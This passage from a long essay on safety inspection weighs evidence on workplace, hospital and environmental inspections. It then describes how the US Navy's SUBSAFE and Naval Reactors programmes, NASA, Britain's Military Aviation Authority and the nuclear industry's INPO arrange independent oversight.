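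Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces. After adjusting for this, the reduction in injuries was 4 per cent, or 0.8 per inspection, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later estimated that the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent, or 2.4 per inspection, over five years.

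Part of the gap probably comes from the longer period. Part may also come from the comparison group. Within three years of the lottery, inspectors had visited 24 per cent of the workplaces not selected in it, and those visits make inspection look less effective than it is. But the researchers chose the method behind the smaller estimate in advance, so they could not have picked it for its result.

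A separate evaluation found even less. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), which Summit Consulting carried out, used a randomised comparison and a comparison of workplaces on either side of the programme's cut-off. Neither showed a statistically significant effect on injuries or violations. The estimates for the worst workplaces consistently pointed to fewer injuries, which is consistent with a small real effect that the data were too noisy to confirm.

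These studies suggest that one inspection of a dangerous workplace prevents 4 to 9 per cent of its serious injuries for several years. Even the lower figure would make inspection worthwhile for society. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented, and Johnson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50,000 for the economic cost of one such injury. This comparison leaves out what firms spent on complying.

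The prospect of inspection also affected workplaces that inspectors did not visit. For the 2017 report, Johnson and colleagues followed the inspected firms' other sites. The rate of serious injuries at these sites fell by 2.2 per cent over the next four years, and by 7.7 per cent at those in the same OSHA region as the inspected site. The researchers detected no effect at neighbouring workplaces owned by other firms.

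This fits the inspection game, because a violation at one site raised the expected penalty for violations at the firm's other sites. OSHA could treat the same violation elsewhere in the firm as a repeat offence, and after a severe violation it gave the firm's other sites priority for inspection. However, the same pattern would appear if a company changed its procedures everywhere after a bad inspection, even if it did not fear another visit.

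### Where to send inspectors

A regulator that cannot inspect every workplace may prevent more injuries by targeting its inspections than by choosing sites at random. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate which workplaces would benefit most from an inspection, and concluded that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

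Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, based on an experiment with an environmental regulator in India. They doubled the rate of inspection at some industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with pollution standards improved only slightly, and the researchers suspected that the visits had gone to the wrong plants. They then modelled how the regulator used the inspections it could direct itself. It visited half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times a year. In the model, visits that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

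The experiment shows only that extra random visits did little, while the threefold figure comes from a simulation and depends on its model being right. Both studies also concern harms that are recorded before an inspector arrives, such as injuries. Even in India, the researchers judged the regulator's information on pollution to be poor. A plant whose emergency pump has seized looks the same as one whose pump works, so inspectors looking for hidden failures have much less information for choosing which plants to visit. They can still give priority to the most important controls or to plants with poor maintenance records. Some random visits would remain useful because they find faults where nobody expects them and stop well-regarded plants from assuming that no inspector will come.

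### How long the effect lasts

A study of American hospitals suggests that some effects of inspection last only as long as the inspectors stay. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stays for a week. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation or its reputation (*Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared elderly and disabled patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme, who arrived during inspection weeks with those who arrived in the three weeks before or after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 (*Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*).

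Patients who arrived during survey weeks were less likely to die within 30 days. The difference was largest in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, Barnett and colleagues put the reduction at 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.74, so it could have been very small. The number of patients and their length of stay did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that hospitals were turning difficult cases away.

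Nobody knows what hospital staff did differently during the surveys. Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) reports no change in pressure ulcers or non-fatal cardiac arrests and only a small fall in preventable complications after surgery. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, suggests that close observation might sharpen clinicians' attention. Hospitals also knew during the comparison weeks that a survey would come sooner or later, so the study measures the added effect of the inspectors' presence and leaves out any benefit from expecting them.

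In *Motivating process compliance through individual electronic monitoring*, Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, using electronic monitors that recorded whether each person followed hand-hygiene rules. Compliance rose at first and then gradually declined. According to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018), after three years it had returned to its first-month level, although the researchers calculated that it would take ten years to fall to where it had been before monitoring began.

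In some hospital units, managers stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting dispenser use. Hand-washing compliance there fell below its level before monitoring began. Staff who get used to washing their hands for a monitor may lose some of their own reasons for doing it. If so, a hospital that starts checking and then stops is worse off than if it had never checked. The evidence is weaker than a trial would give, because the units that stopped may have differed from the others. The monitoring was also continuous, whereas most inspectors come once a year or less.

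The contrast between hospitals and workplaces may arise because people change different things in each. A machine guard fitted after an inspection stays in place when the inspector leaves, while extra attention at a bedside lasts only as long as somebody makes the effort. If so, inspection should have more lasting effects on equipment than on habits, although drift does most of its damage through habits.

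Research on accreditation as a whole is more favourable but harder to interpret. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021), a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study found that accreditation did harm overall. The studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Some of them compared hospitals that met the standards well with hospitals that met them badly. Well-run hospitals may meet the standards better and have lower mortality for reasons unrelated to inspection.

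*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with hospitals accredited by Det Norske Veritas. Only one of 24 outcomes, deaths from heart failure, differed significantly. Even if the accreditors were equally good, 24 independent tests would have about a 71 per cent chance of producing at least one significant difference, so the result is no reason to prefer either. The study also cannot show whether accreditation works, because every hospital in it was accredited.

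### Announced and unannounced visits

None of these studies compares announced with unannounced visits, so the case for unannounced visits has to rest mainly on how notice affects detection. If the cook knows the date, the officer's chance of finding the wedge might drop from 0.5 to 0.02. Each visit would then cost a neglectful cook only 4 on average, less than the 10 he saves each month, so even monthly visits would not persuade him to keep the door shut in between.

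Notice matters much less for faults that take months to put right. A week's notice of an ultrasonic test would not have let Portsmouth Naval Shipyard hide hundreds of badly brazed joints. Announcing a visit also means that the right engineers are there to answer questions and the records are ready. People repair real faults while preparing, although they may also just rehearse for the inspectors.

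Even unannounced inspections may not show normal conditions. If hospital staff become more careful when surveyors arrive, as the mortality study suggests, the surveyors see better practice than patients normally get. Inspectors can partly correct for this by checking things that staff cannot change on the spot, such as stock levels, wear on equipment and records made weeks earlier.

Unannounced visits can still be predictable. A hospital that has just been surveyed knows the next survey is at least 18 months away, so managers who think only about the inspectors could let standards slip for that long without risk of being caught. The Joint Commission could remove this safe period by making a visit equally likely in every month. If the average gap stayed at 27 months, the chance would be 3.7 per cent a month, but about a quarter of hospitals would wait more than three years.

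Long gaps matter for hidden failures. With a test every twelve months, the latch is out of action 4.8 per cent of the time. If the tests come at random, still averaging one a year, this rises to 9.1 per cent:

λ / (λ + 1/T) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1)

Regular tests find faults caused by wear sooner, on average, than the same number of random tests, because a failure is more likely to fall in a long gap between tests than a short one. Unpredictable visits are better for faults that people create and can quickly undo. An inspection body can do both by requiring scheduled tests and visiting unannounced to see what happens between them.

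### Rare disasters

People also have reasons to maintain a control that do not depend on inspectors. If neglect adds a chance r of an accident each month, and the accident would cost the operator D, the cook keeps the door shut when:

q × d × L + r × D > g

The federal estimates imply about five serious injuries a year at a typical workplace in the programme, so its managers regularly saw the consequences of poor safety. For a control that guards against a rare disaster, the expected loss r × D may be tiny. A one-in-100,000 monthly chance of losing 100,000 adds only 1 to the expected losses that must outweigh a saving of 10. Managers who take each safe year as reassurance, as NASA's did, will guess r to be even lower. The prospect of inspection then has to provide almost all of the incentive.

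Inspection might therefore matter more for these controls than for the hazards in the studies, because so little else protects them, or less, because the faults are hidden and inspectors are more likely to miss them. Injuries, patient deaths, hand washing and pollution are all common enough to count, but an improvement in any of them does not show that an emergency pump works. A factory could reduce falls and burns after an inspection without anyone testing its shutdown system.

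Repeating these studies with disasters as the outcome would not be feasible. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 9 per cent reduction, researchers would need about 1,800 accidents in each group. If a site had one such accident every thousand years, each group would need nearly two million site-years of data. The California study had 5,593 in total.

Researchers could instead count the controls that fail when tested. An operator with many similar sites could randomly choose which ones get unannounced visits for two years, then test the same controls at every site. If visits halved the share of controls that fail from 10 to 5 per cent, about 430 tests in each group would give the same chance of detecting the difference, or 15 sites per group at 30 tests per site.

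## Whom the inspectors answer to and what they can stop

An inspection changes conduct only if getting caught has consequences, and an inspector who can stop the work imposes one immediately. The ultrasonic team at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard had no such power. It found 20 bad joints on USS Thresher, but it worked for the yard that had to finish the submarine, and the yard's managers decided to stop testing. After Thresher sank, the US Navy changed who receives such findings and what work those people can stop.

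### What a submarine has to prove

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963, less than two months after the loss, and issued its certification rules that December. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, then responsible for the programme's technical requirements, told Congress in 2003 that its only purpose was to keep the sea out of a submarine and to get the boat back to the surface if water came in. Other programmes dealt with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE did not cover whether a boat could carry out its mission.

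Engineers turn this purpose into a *certification boundary* around the hull and every system that holds back seawater or that the crew would need to recover from flooding. The Navy marks the boundary in books of diagrams. It includes a hull valve, for example, but not a galley stove. Auditors therefore have a much shorter list of things to check than if the programme tried to cover everything that might go wrong at sea.

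For everything inside, the Navy requires *objective quality evidence* about the design, material, workmanship and tests. NASA (2002), in a report on a joint study with the Navy, defines this as any statement of fact about quality based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. In practice it consists of records such as weld forms and pressure-test records, each signed by the person who did the work. The Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Without them, Sullivan said, there is no basis for certification, however well the work was done.

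This rule reverses the position at Portsmouth in 1962, when Thresher went to sea with the joints under its insulation because nobody had shown that they were bad. Under SUBSAFE, an unrecorded required test counts against the submarine even if the joint is perfect, so a yard can no longer release a submarine sooner by abandoning a survey halfway.

Equipment also loses its certification when someone works on it. If a fitter opens a certified valve, a procedure called re-entry control requires someone to authorise the job, the fitter to follow written instructions, and an independent person to review the records before the valve counts as certified again. This guards against faults introduced during maintenance. Scheduled inspections deal with wear. They are much harder to put off because the Navy can forbid a submarine to submerge if it has missed one, unless headquarters approves a waiver.

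Auditors check the system in two ways. A *certification audit* examines a planned sample of one submarine's records and installed equipment as she finishes construction or a major overhaul. A *functional audit* examines an organisation, including its procedures and the work under way. Shipyards, contractors, the fleet and the headquarters that runs the programme all undergo functional audits. A sample can easily miss an isolated fault on one boat, so the Navy also has to know whether the yard's methods produce sound work.

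Signed evidence is only as reliable as the people who sign it. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud over steel castings for Navy submarines. She had falsified strength and toughness results for more than thirty years, from 1985. An auditor who checks only that a certificate exists and carries the right signature would miss this kind of fraud, so someone has to test the steel again to catch it.

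### Three people who can say no

In the shuttle programme, the booster project manager imposed a bar on flying and then waived it for six flights in a row. SUBSAFE divides those powers among three offices. A programme manager builds or overhauls the boats and answers for their cost and schedule. A technical authority, made up of engineers who each hold a formal warrant for a particular subject, sets the engineering standards and decides whether to accept any departure from them. A safety office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone's compliance with it.

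The programme manager must meet the standards but cannot relax them. When a boat is ready for sea trials, the manager presents the evidence to a certifying admiral, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office present and in agreement. According to Sullivan, any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. A second review follows the trials, before the boat may operate without restriction.

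The power to stop a boat also protects the safety office. NASA's visitors thought the office was relatively immune to budget pressure, and summed up the reason as "no certification, no submarine". The Navy needs the office's signature before a boat can sail, so the office is harder to cut than inspectors usually are once they stop finding faults.

The safety office is more separate from the managers of new submarines than from the managers of those already in service. NASA's report shows that in 2002 programme managers for new submarines reported through an executive to an assistant secretary of the Navy. The safety office reported through the Naval Sea Systems Command, the successor to the Bureau of Ships, to the Chief of Naval Operations, so the two lines met only at the Secretary of the Navy. But managers of submarines already in service reported to the same deputy commander as the safety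 office, and Sullivan's testimony shows that the deputy commander also certified submarines after a major overhaul.

NASA's team concluded that the safety office kept its independence from these managers, but didn't explain what would protect it if their shared superior were in a hurry. One safeguard was that a different directorate had final authority over technical requirements. The Navy had weakened this safeguard a little by letting some local organisations, including Portsmouth, decide on departures from the standards within set limits, partly to cope with staff cuts. One would want the separation to be strongest during overhauls, since Thresher was in overhaul.

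### How the programme itself drifted

SUBSAFE had audits from 1963, and by 1974 the Navy had gathered its rules, after 37 changes, into a single manual. In 1984 the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered a thorough evaluation to check whether the programme had kept its original discipline. In September 1985 the command set up the safety office as an independent organisation within its submarine directorate. The office's audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary. Components also began to fail often enough to raise doubts about the quality of the work.

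The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior people experienced in designing, building, testing and maintaining submarines. They examined the submarine facilities alongside the auditors, and the loss of Challenger in January 1986 made their work more urgent. Sullivan reported that they found complacency caused by past success and a lax attitude to whether parts of each submarine were built as the approved design required. Standards were "beginning to be seen as goals vice [instead of] hard requirements".

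Admiral Hyman Rickover, who founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had met the same attitude in industry while building the first nuclear ships. In *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, Duncan (1990) recounts that standards Rickover had taken at face value turned out to be only goals, and that suppliers treated exact procedures as useful guides. By the mid-1980s, people held this attitude inside a programme that the Navy had created to stamp it out, even though the staff knew why the programme existed.

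The programme may have drifted because it had no independent safety office until 1985, and one of the lessons the Navy drew was that safety organisations need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure. But Sullivan did not say who had carried out the earlier audits or how often, so his account does not show whether the cause was a lack of independence or twenty years of success, which would have made any auditor less suspicious. The Navy did order its evaluation before the new office existed and before any certified boat had sunk, whereas NASA learned of its own drift from an accident.

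Staff cuts later strained the programme in a different way. The Navy closed four shipyards during the 1990s, and by 1998 the Naval Sea Systems Command was losing about 750 engineers a year. By 2002 it had hired about 1,000, for a net gain of 300, but Sullivan still told Congress that he was worried about its ability to oversee submarine construction and maintenance in the near future. Audits had revealed drift in standards, but a shortage of people able to carry out good audits would be harder to detect that way.

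### What the loss record shows

The programme's reputation rests on a fall in submarine losses. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and only one in the next forty years. That submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and had never received SUBSAFE certification. The Navy lost no submarine at sea in the two decades after Sullivan gave these figures.

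If submarines had kept sinking at the old rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 13 in those forty years. The chance of losing one or none would have been about one in 40,000, so the danger did fall. It is much less clear that it fell in 1963. The earlier period includes the small, primitive boats of the First World War and the rushed training of the Second. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost only three submarines: Cochino to a battery fire in 1949, Stickleback to a collision in 1958, and Thresher.

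Adding Scorpion makes four losses in 58 years. If the danger had been constant, the chance of at least three falling in the first 18 years would be about 9 per cent. Even this comparison is biased in SUBSAFE's favour, because the Navy started the programme in response to the loss of Thresher, so the earlier period was certain to end with a loss. Without Thresher, the comparison is two losses in 17 years against one in 40, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Counting by years also leaves out how many boats were at sea and how long they spent submerged.

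No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has been lost, but that record excludes Scorpion. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that SUBSAFE would not have prevented her loss, but the cause is still disputed, so that judgement carries less weight than the fact that she was uncertified.

Better design, better training and nuclear propulsion could also explain the improvement. A nuclear submarine doesn't need to come up for air to run its engines, which keeps it away from surface ships, and it can use its power to drive upwards. SUBSAFE imposed new design requirements, so nobody can fully separate its effect from that of better design.

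Other navies provide a rough test. The Soviet Union lost the nuclear submarines K-8 in 1970, K-219 in 1986 and Komsomolets in 1989, and Russia lost Kursk in 2000, so nuclear propulsion was clearly not enough to keep boats safe. But all four disasters involved a fire or an explosion on board, and SUBSAFE does not cover fires or weapons. Something else, perhaps design, training or other safety programmes, must explain much of the difference between the American and Soviet records.

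Britain has not lost a submarine at sea since HMS Affray in 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE began. France lost two diesel submarines, Minerve in 1968 and Eurydice in 1970, and none since. Both navies had fewer boats than the US Navy, so fewer losses would be expected, but their records suggest that submarines became safer in several countries at around the same time.

The case for SUBSAFE is stronger when it rests on particular faults. Thresher sailed with thousands of joints that nobody had tested properly and an emergency system that froze in about thirty seconds. The programme's rules make it difficult for either fault to recur unless several people sign a false record or agree to a waiver. In January 2005 the SUBSAFE-certified submarine USS San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor and tore open her bow, but her crew got her to the surface.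 This was a severe test of the controls that SUBSAFE protects, although one survival is much weaker evidence than a long series would be.

### Naval Reactors

By contrast, the Navy's reactor organisation, *Naval Reactors*, which Rickover built from the late 1940s, is responsible for every stage of a nuclear plant, from design to operation and maintenance. NASA (2003), the second report of the joint study, found that it had no separate safety or quality office and considered that it did not need one. Any critical decision required the agreement of the programme manager and the technical managers for all the systems affected.

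Formally, this resembles the booster project at Marshall, where the people responsible for the hardware also judged its safety. But shipyards, contractors and crews did most of the building and operating, and Naval Reactors watched them without running their day-to-day schedules. Rickover also held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (later the Department of Energy), so when the Navy's hierarchy did not want to give him authority over something, he could often claim it through the commission. A committee of outside experts also reviewed his reactor designs.

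Rickover's reporting system was meant to stop anyone from filtering information. In 1980 Naval Reactors had 17 field offices at laboratories, shipyards and other sites. Duncan describes how each field representative wrote to Rickover every week and attached separate reports by his assistants. The representative did not see an assistant's report until it was signed, and he could not change its wording. He could add comments or cross out a paragraph that he thought minor, but the crossed-out words had to stay legible. Under these rules, NASA headquarters would at least have received the full eighteen-page analysis along with the single chart, which did not mention temperature.

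Contractors reported as well. Sixteen people telephoned Rickover on Mondays and Fridays, the same sixteen and four more on Wednesdays, and nineteen others on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Representatives had to call even when they had nothing to report. When a component failed, Rickover could hear about it from the contractor, from his own man on site, and from engineers in Washington who worried about different consequences. A manager who concealed a problem risked having one of the others report it.

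Field representatives could point out what was wrong but were forbidden to tell a contractor how to fix it, because the contractor could then blame them for the result. They and their families were not allowed to socialise with the contractor's staff. Duncan explains that a representative in a shipyard heard a reasonable explanation for every delay and could easily come to see problems as the yard did.

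A private utility, Duquesne, operated the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which used a reactor that Rickover's organisation had developed. A representative of that organisation was always on watch in the control room and could order the plant to shut down. In about 25 years the representatives did this twice, both times in 1958. On 15 March the man on watch thought the operators were cooling the reactor too fast, and on 10 June the nuclear instruments were faulty. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an executive from another utility objected that an outsider with this power could disturb the rest of an electricity network. A Duquesne executive conceded that the requirement had not been a burden.

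Rickover thought the representatives deserved much of the credit for Shippingport's record, while some of his engineers thought he exaggerated their role and that the design and construction mattered more. The representatives intervened twice in 25 years, which fits both views. Operators who know that someone can stop them may correct their own errors first, but a well-designed plant with good operators would also need few interventions.

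Naval Reactors also sent a team of about a dozen to each shipyard that did nuclear work. The yards knew the dates a month or two ahead. In a *vertical audit*, inspectors followed one complicated job from the first work order to the final test, checking every drawing, tool, material record and signature. On one visit, an engineer noticed that the yard's own quality group showed its preliminary reports to the people it had just audited. This let them correct mistakes, but he warned that they could also press the group to change its findings.

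Rickover's position was never secure, because the Navy and the commission had to agree every two years to keep him, and each renewal was harder than the last. He kept his job largely because he had support in Congress. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan set an eight-year term for his successors by executive order, and Congress later put it into law. Most naval officers change jobs every few years, but a director who serves for eight years will still be there when many of the consequences of his decisions appear, and does not need to please the admirals who would pick him for his next post.

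Duncan reports that none of Rickover's reactors had suffered an accident even remotely as serious as Three Mile Island. By 2003, NASA counted over 5,400 reactor-years of operation in the programme. Even if no such accident had occurred by then, the record would rule out only rates above about one in 1,800 reactor-years, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That is still far stronger evidence than 24 shuttle flights. But the Department of Energy prepared Duncan's book, which is a reason for caution about the book's praise for the methods behind the record.

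### The fleet's examining boards

A certified submarine with a sound reactor still needs a crew who can operate it, and crews forget what they have learned. In the programme's early years, engineers from Naval Reactors examined each crew before a new reactor first started up and again after refuelling. They also meant to examine the crew of every operating ship every two years, but by 1964 the fleet had grown too large for that.

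Handing ship examinations to the fleet raised a problem of authority. Rickover was an engineer and could not give orders to officers who commanded ships at sea, but as an official of the Atomic Energy Commission he was responsible for the safe operation of naval reactors. Duncan credits Rickover's deputy, William Wegner, with a solution that used this responsibility. Boards of nuclear-trained officers from the fleet would examine the ships, and Rickover would choose every member and receive a copy of every report.

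There were three boards in the Atlantic and two in the Pacific, and they visited each nuclear ship at least once a year. Most ships had about six months' notice, but one with a poor record might get 48 hours. The board for a submarine consisted of a captain who had commanded a submarine and three lieutenant commanders who had been engineer officers. In the examination Duncan describes, its members boarded from a tug just before the submarine turned out to sea, went through her records for about four hours and then set drills, such as a sudden reactor shutdown while submerged. They noted the time of each action and questioned the crew individually. The ship's captain remained responsible for her safety throughout and could stop any drill.

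The board graded the ship in six areas, including operations, radiation control and the crew's knowledge. Members usually agreed on a grade quickly. When they differed, mostly three to one, each had to give reasons and either persuade the rest or be persuaded. They did not vote, because the dissenter might have been standing where he could see something important that the others missed. The drills were the hardest part to grade. To judge whether a sailor had acted correctly, members reconstructed what he had been told at that moment.

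Before the formal report went up the chain of command, the board's senior member met privately with the ship's captain and the captain's immediate superior, the squadron commander, to discuss weaknesses among the crew. These two officers had prepared the ship but did not write the report.

The commanders of the Atlantic and Pacific fleets set up *propulsion examining boards* for ships with boilers or gas turbines. Preparing these ships was the job of a type commander, the admiral responsible for maintaining and training all ships of one kind. The board sent its report to the fleet commander above him and gave him a copy, so he could not withhold a bad result to keep a ship on schedule. A ship had to pass one examination before lighting her boilers after a long repair, and another before she could be certified ready for fleet operations or leave on deployment.

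The boards' members had recently done the jobs they examined, experience that independent inspectors often lack. But they were also judging colleagues they might later serve with, which could have made them lenient. Rickover's power to choose the members guarded against this, as long as the person choosing wanted strict examiners.

### Borrowing the Navy's arrangements

NASA began a joint study with the Navy in August 2002, months before it lost a second shuttle. In December the NASA team listed the Navy's arrangement for independently checking compliance as one the agency might adopt. In the week of 13 January 2003, forty Navy staff went to the Kennedy Space Center to learn how NASA prepared the shuttle. Columbia took off on 16 January, and foam struck its wing. The shuttle broke up on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

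The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as examples. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to own the shuttle's engineering requirements and decide on all waivers. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This division of powers was close to SUBSAFE's. In 2005 NASA gave the role to its chief engineer, who issued warrants to individual engineers, as the Navy did. NASA later moved most of the authority to senior engineers at its field centres, who still did not report to the programme managers.

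The new arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the vehicle, since the crew could take refuge in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that delay would put more pressure on later flights. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely, but this is poor evidence that he was right, just as the 24 safe flights before Challenger were poor evidence that the shuttle was safe.

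The officials who decided to launch Challenger in 1986 did not know that engineers had objected. In 2006, an objection to another shuttle launch reached NASA's administrator in plain terms, and he openly rejected it. The technical authority could not stop the launch. The final decision belonged to the administrator, who also had to finish building the space station before the shuttle retired. Under SUBSAFE, the objectors could have held up certification until somebody resolved the problem.

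Britain's reform followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. Soon after the plane refuelled in the air, fuel leaked on to a hot pipe and caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The manufacturer wrote it, an outside adviser endorsed it and a Ministry of Defence project team accepted it, all assuming that an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe. The team's leader was responsible for airworthiness as well as cost and delivery.

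Haddon-Cave compared the case with Columbia and recommended a separate regulator. The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft and audits the army, navy and air force from outside their chains of command, though it remains part of the ministry. It can refuse or withdraw the approvals that organisations need to design or maintain military aircraft. Within each service, named officers called duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life and are expected to stop flying if they cannot justify that risk.

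Britain therefore kept the routine power to stop flying inside the chain of command and gave it to individuals, while the regulator checks how they use it. Duty holders know their aircraft and can act the same day, but they also have missions to carry out. NASA's technical authority is closer to the engineering decisions and further from command. Neither country can show from accident figures that its reform worked. The shuttle made only 22 more flights before it retired in 2011, and fatal accidents in British military aviation are too few to compare one decade with another.

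### What independence costs

Inspectors who are further from the work may understand it less. In *Naval Reactors (NR)*, Krahn, a former Naval Reactors engineer, explains that Rickover's organisation wanted its engineers to be as good as the contractors' best because it would otherwise have had to rely on the contractors' proposals, and could not have spotted weaknesses in their work or forced them to improve. Krahn contrasts this "technical direction" with the "management oversight" practised by the Department of Energy.

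Keeping inspectors at that level required selective hiring and long training. Recruits to headquarters had to be in the top tenth of their class at a respected university and went through three technical interviews before a final one with the admiral. They took an introductory course in their first six months and, after some time on the job, spent another six months at a graduate-level school of reactor engineering. From the 1960s the organisation almost stopped hiring experienced people from outside. This may have made it more consistent, but it also lost a source of people who had seen the job done differently.

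The inspectors' careers also suffered. Rickover thought that nobody could master nuclear work in an ordinary posting of three or four years, so he had his engineering officers' tours extended. According to Krahn, this "doomed" their chances of promotion, because the Navy expected them to move between departments. Some resigned and stayed on as civilians, and others left the programme. An organisation that wants inspectors to stay long enough to become experts may have to create a separate career path for them.

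Independent inspectors can also lose the trust of the people they inspect. Shipyard workers and managers called Rickover's representatives his "spies", according to the foreword to Duncan's book. Staff who expect a report to reach an angry superior have a reason to hide small mistakes, which are often the first sign of a larger fault. Reports from several sources make mistakes harder to hide, but a fitter who drops a tool into a pipe while alone can still keep quiet.

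Portsmouth Naval Shipyard later protected candour without giving up outside checks. When something went wrong on non-nuclear work, the yard called a meeting within a day or two, where those involved gave their own accounts. Under an agreement with the union, managers could not use the results to discipline anyone, though they could punish a worker who failed to report a mistake. If the problem might affect other yards, Portsmouth had to warn them within 24 hours and explain the cause within ten days. In 2002 NASA's team reported about 140 of these meetings a year. An auditor would need to interpret that figure carefully, because it would fall if the yard made fewer mistakes or if workers stopped admitting them.

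## Who employs and pays the inspectors

The US Navy runs its submarine programme itself, so it could place the auditors in a separate office and give them the power to withhold a certificate. Most hazardous industries consist of private companies, and somebody has to decide who chooses their inspectors, who pays them and who can dismiss them.

Inspectors may work for the government, for other organisations in the same industry, for an outside auditor hired by the company being inspected, or for the company itself. American nuclear plants have both government inspectors and visiting peers. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must hire auditors and submit their reports to the regulator. At Boeing, employees approve much of the company's work on the aviation regulator's behalf.

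| Inspector | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspector at a US nuclear plant | The regulator | The plant's owner, through fees the regulator sets | The regulator |
| Visiting peer at a US nuclear plant | An industry body | All the plant owners, through dues | The industry body, or the company that lent the peer |
| Auditor in Gujarat before reform | The inspected factory | The inspected factory | The inspected factory, by hiring someone else next year |
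| Boeing employee acting for the regulator | Boeing, subject to the regulator's approval | Boeing | Boeing, though the regulator can also withdraw the authority |

The inspected industry pays for the inspections in every case. The arrangements differ mainly in whether inspectors can lose income or their jobs for reporting bad news.

### Peers in nuclear power

US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March. They expected the public and the government to blame the whole industry for any further accident, so each utility had reason to care how the others ran their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

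INPO described how it is funded and staffed in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Utility chief executives sit on INPO's board and approve its dues, which provide most of its budget of about $110 million. Each utility pays according to how many sites and reactors it has. About a third of the technical staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

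A team visits each plant about every two years. Full peer reviews, which usually involve 18 to 25 people, alternate with shorter visits whose size depends on how well the plant has been doing. The core team on a shorter visit to a good plant has only four members. Evaluators watch the operators handle simulated emergencies and try to see the plant when it is busy, such as during refuelling. They judge the plant against standards of excellence that often go beyond the law. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's data and send its managers a summary twice a quarter.

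The evaluators finish by grading the plant from 1 to 5 and tell the utility's chief executive the result in person. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the grades to 1983, when INPO gave each chief executive an assessment of his own stations at an annual workshop. A grade of 5 means the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced, and by 2007 no plant had received that grade for more than a decade.

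INPO and its members keep the grades and reports confidential, and members avoid using INPO's documents in lawsuits. INPO argues that staff speak frankly only because they trust it to use what they say privately and constructively. But the secrecy also prevents people living near a plant from finding out its grade or checking whether the utility has fixed the problems INPO's team found.

A bad grade can still raise a utility's insurance premiums, because members have told INPO to share its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. If a utility does not respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but it said that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. The NRC requires operators to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident,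 so a utility could not simply operate without cover.

The NRC is separate from INPO but makes INPO's findings harder to ignore. Under an agreement between them, INPO gives the NRC operating data, and NRC staff may observe evaluations if the utility consents. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules, it first tells the utility. If the utility does not report the breach, INPO must make sure that the NRC hears of it.

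Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much a regulator's backing can matter. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the disapproval of other chief executives had not been enough by itself to change how the company ran it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote to the company's board about its management, and the two most senior executives left in 1988.

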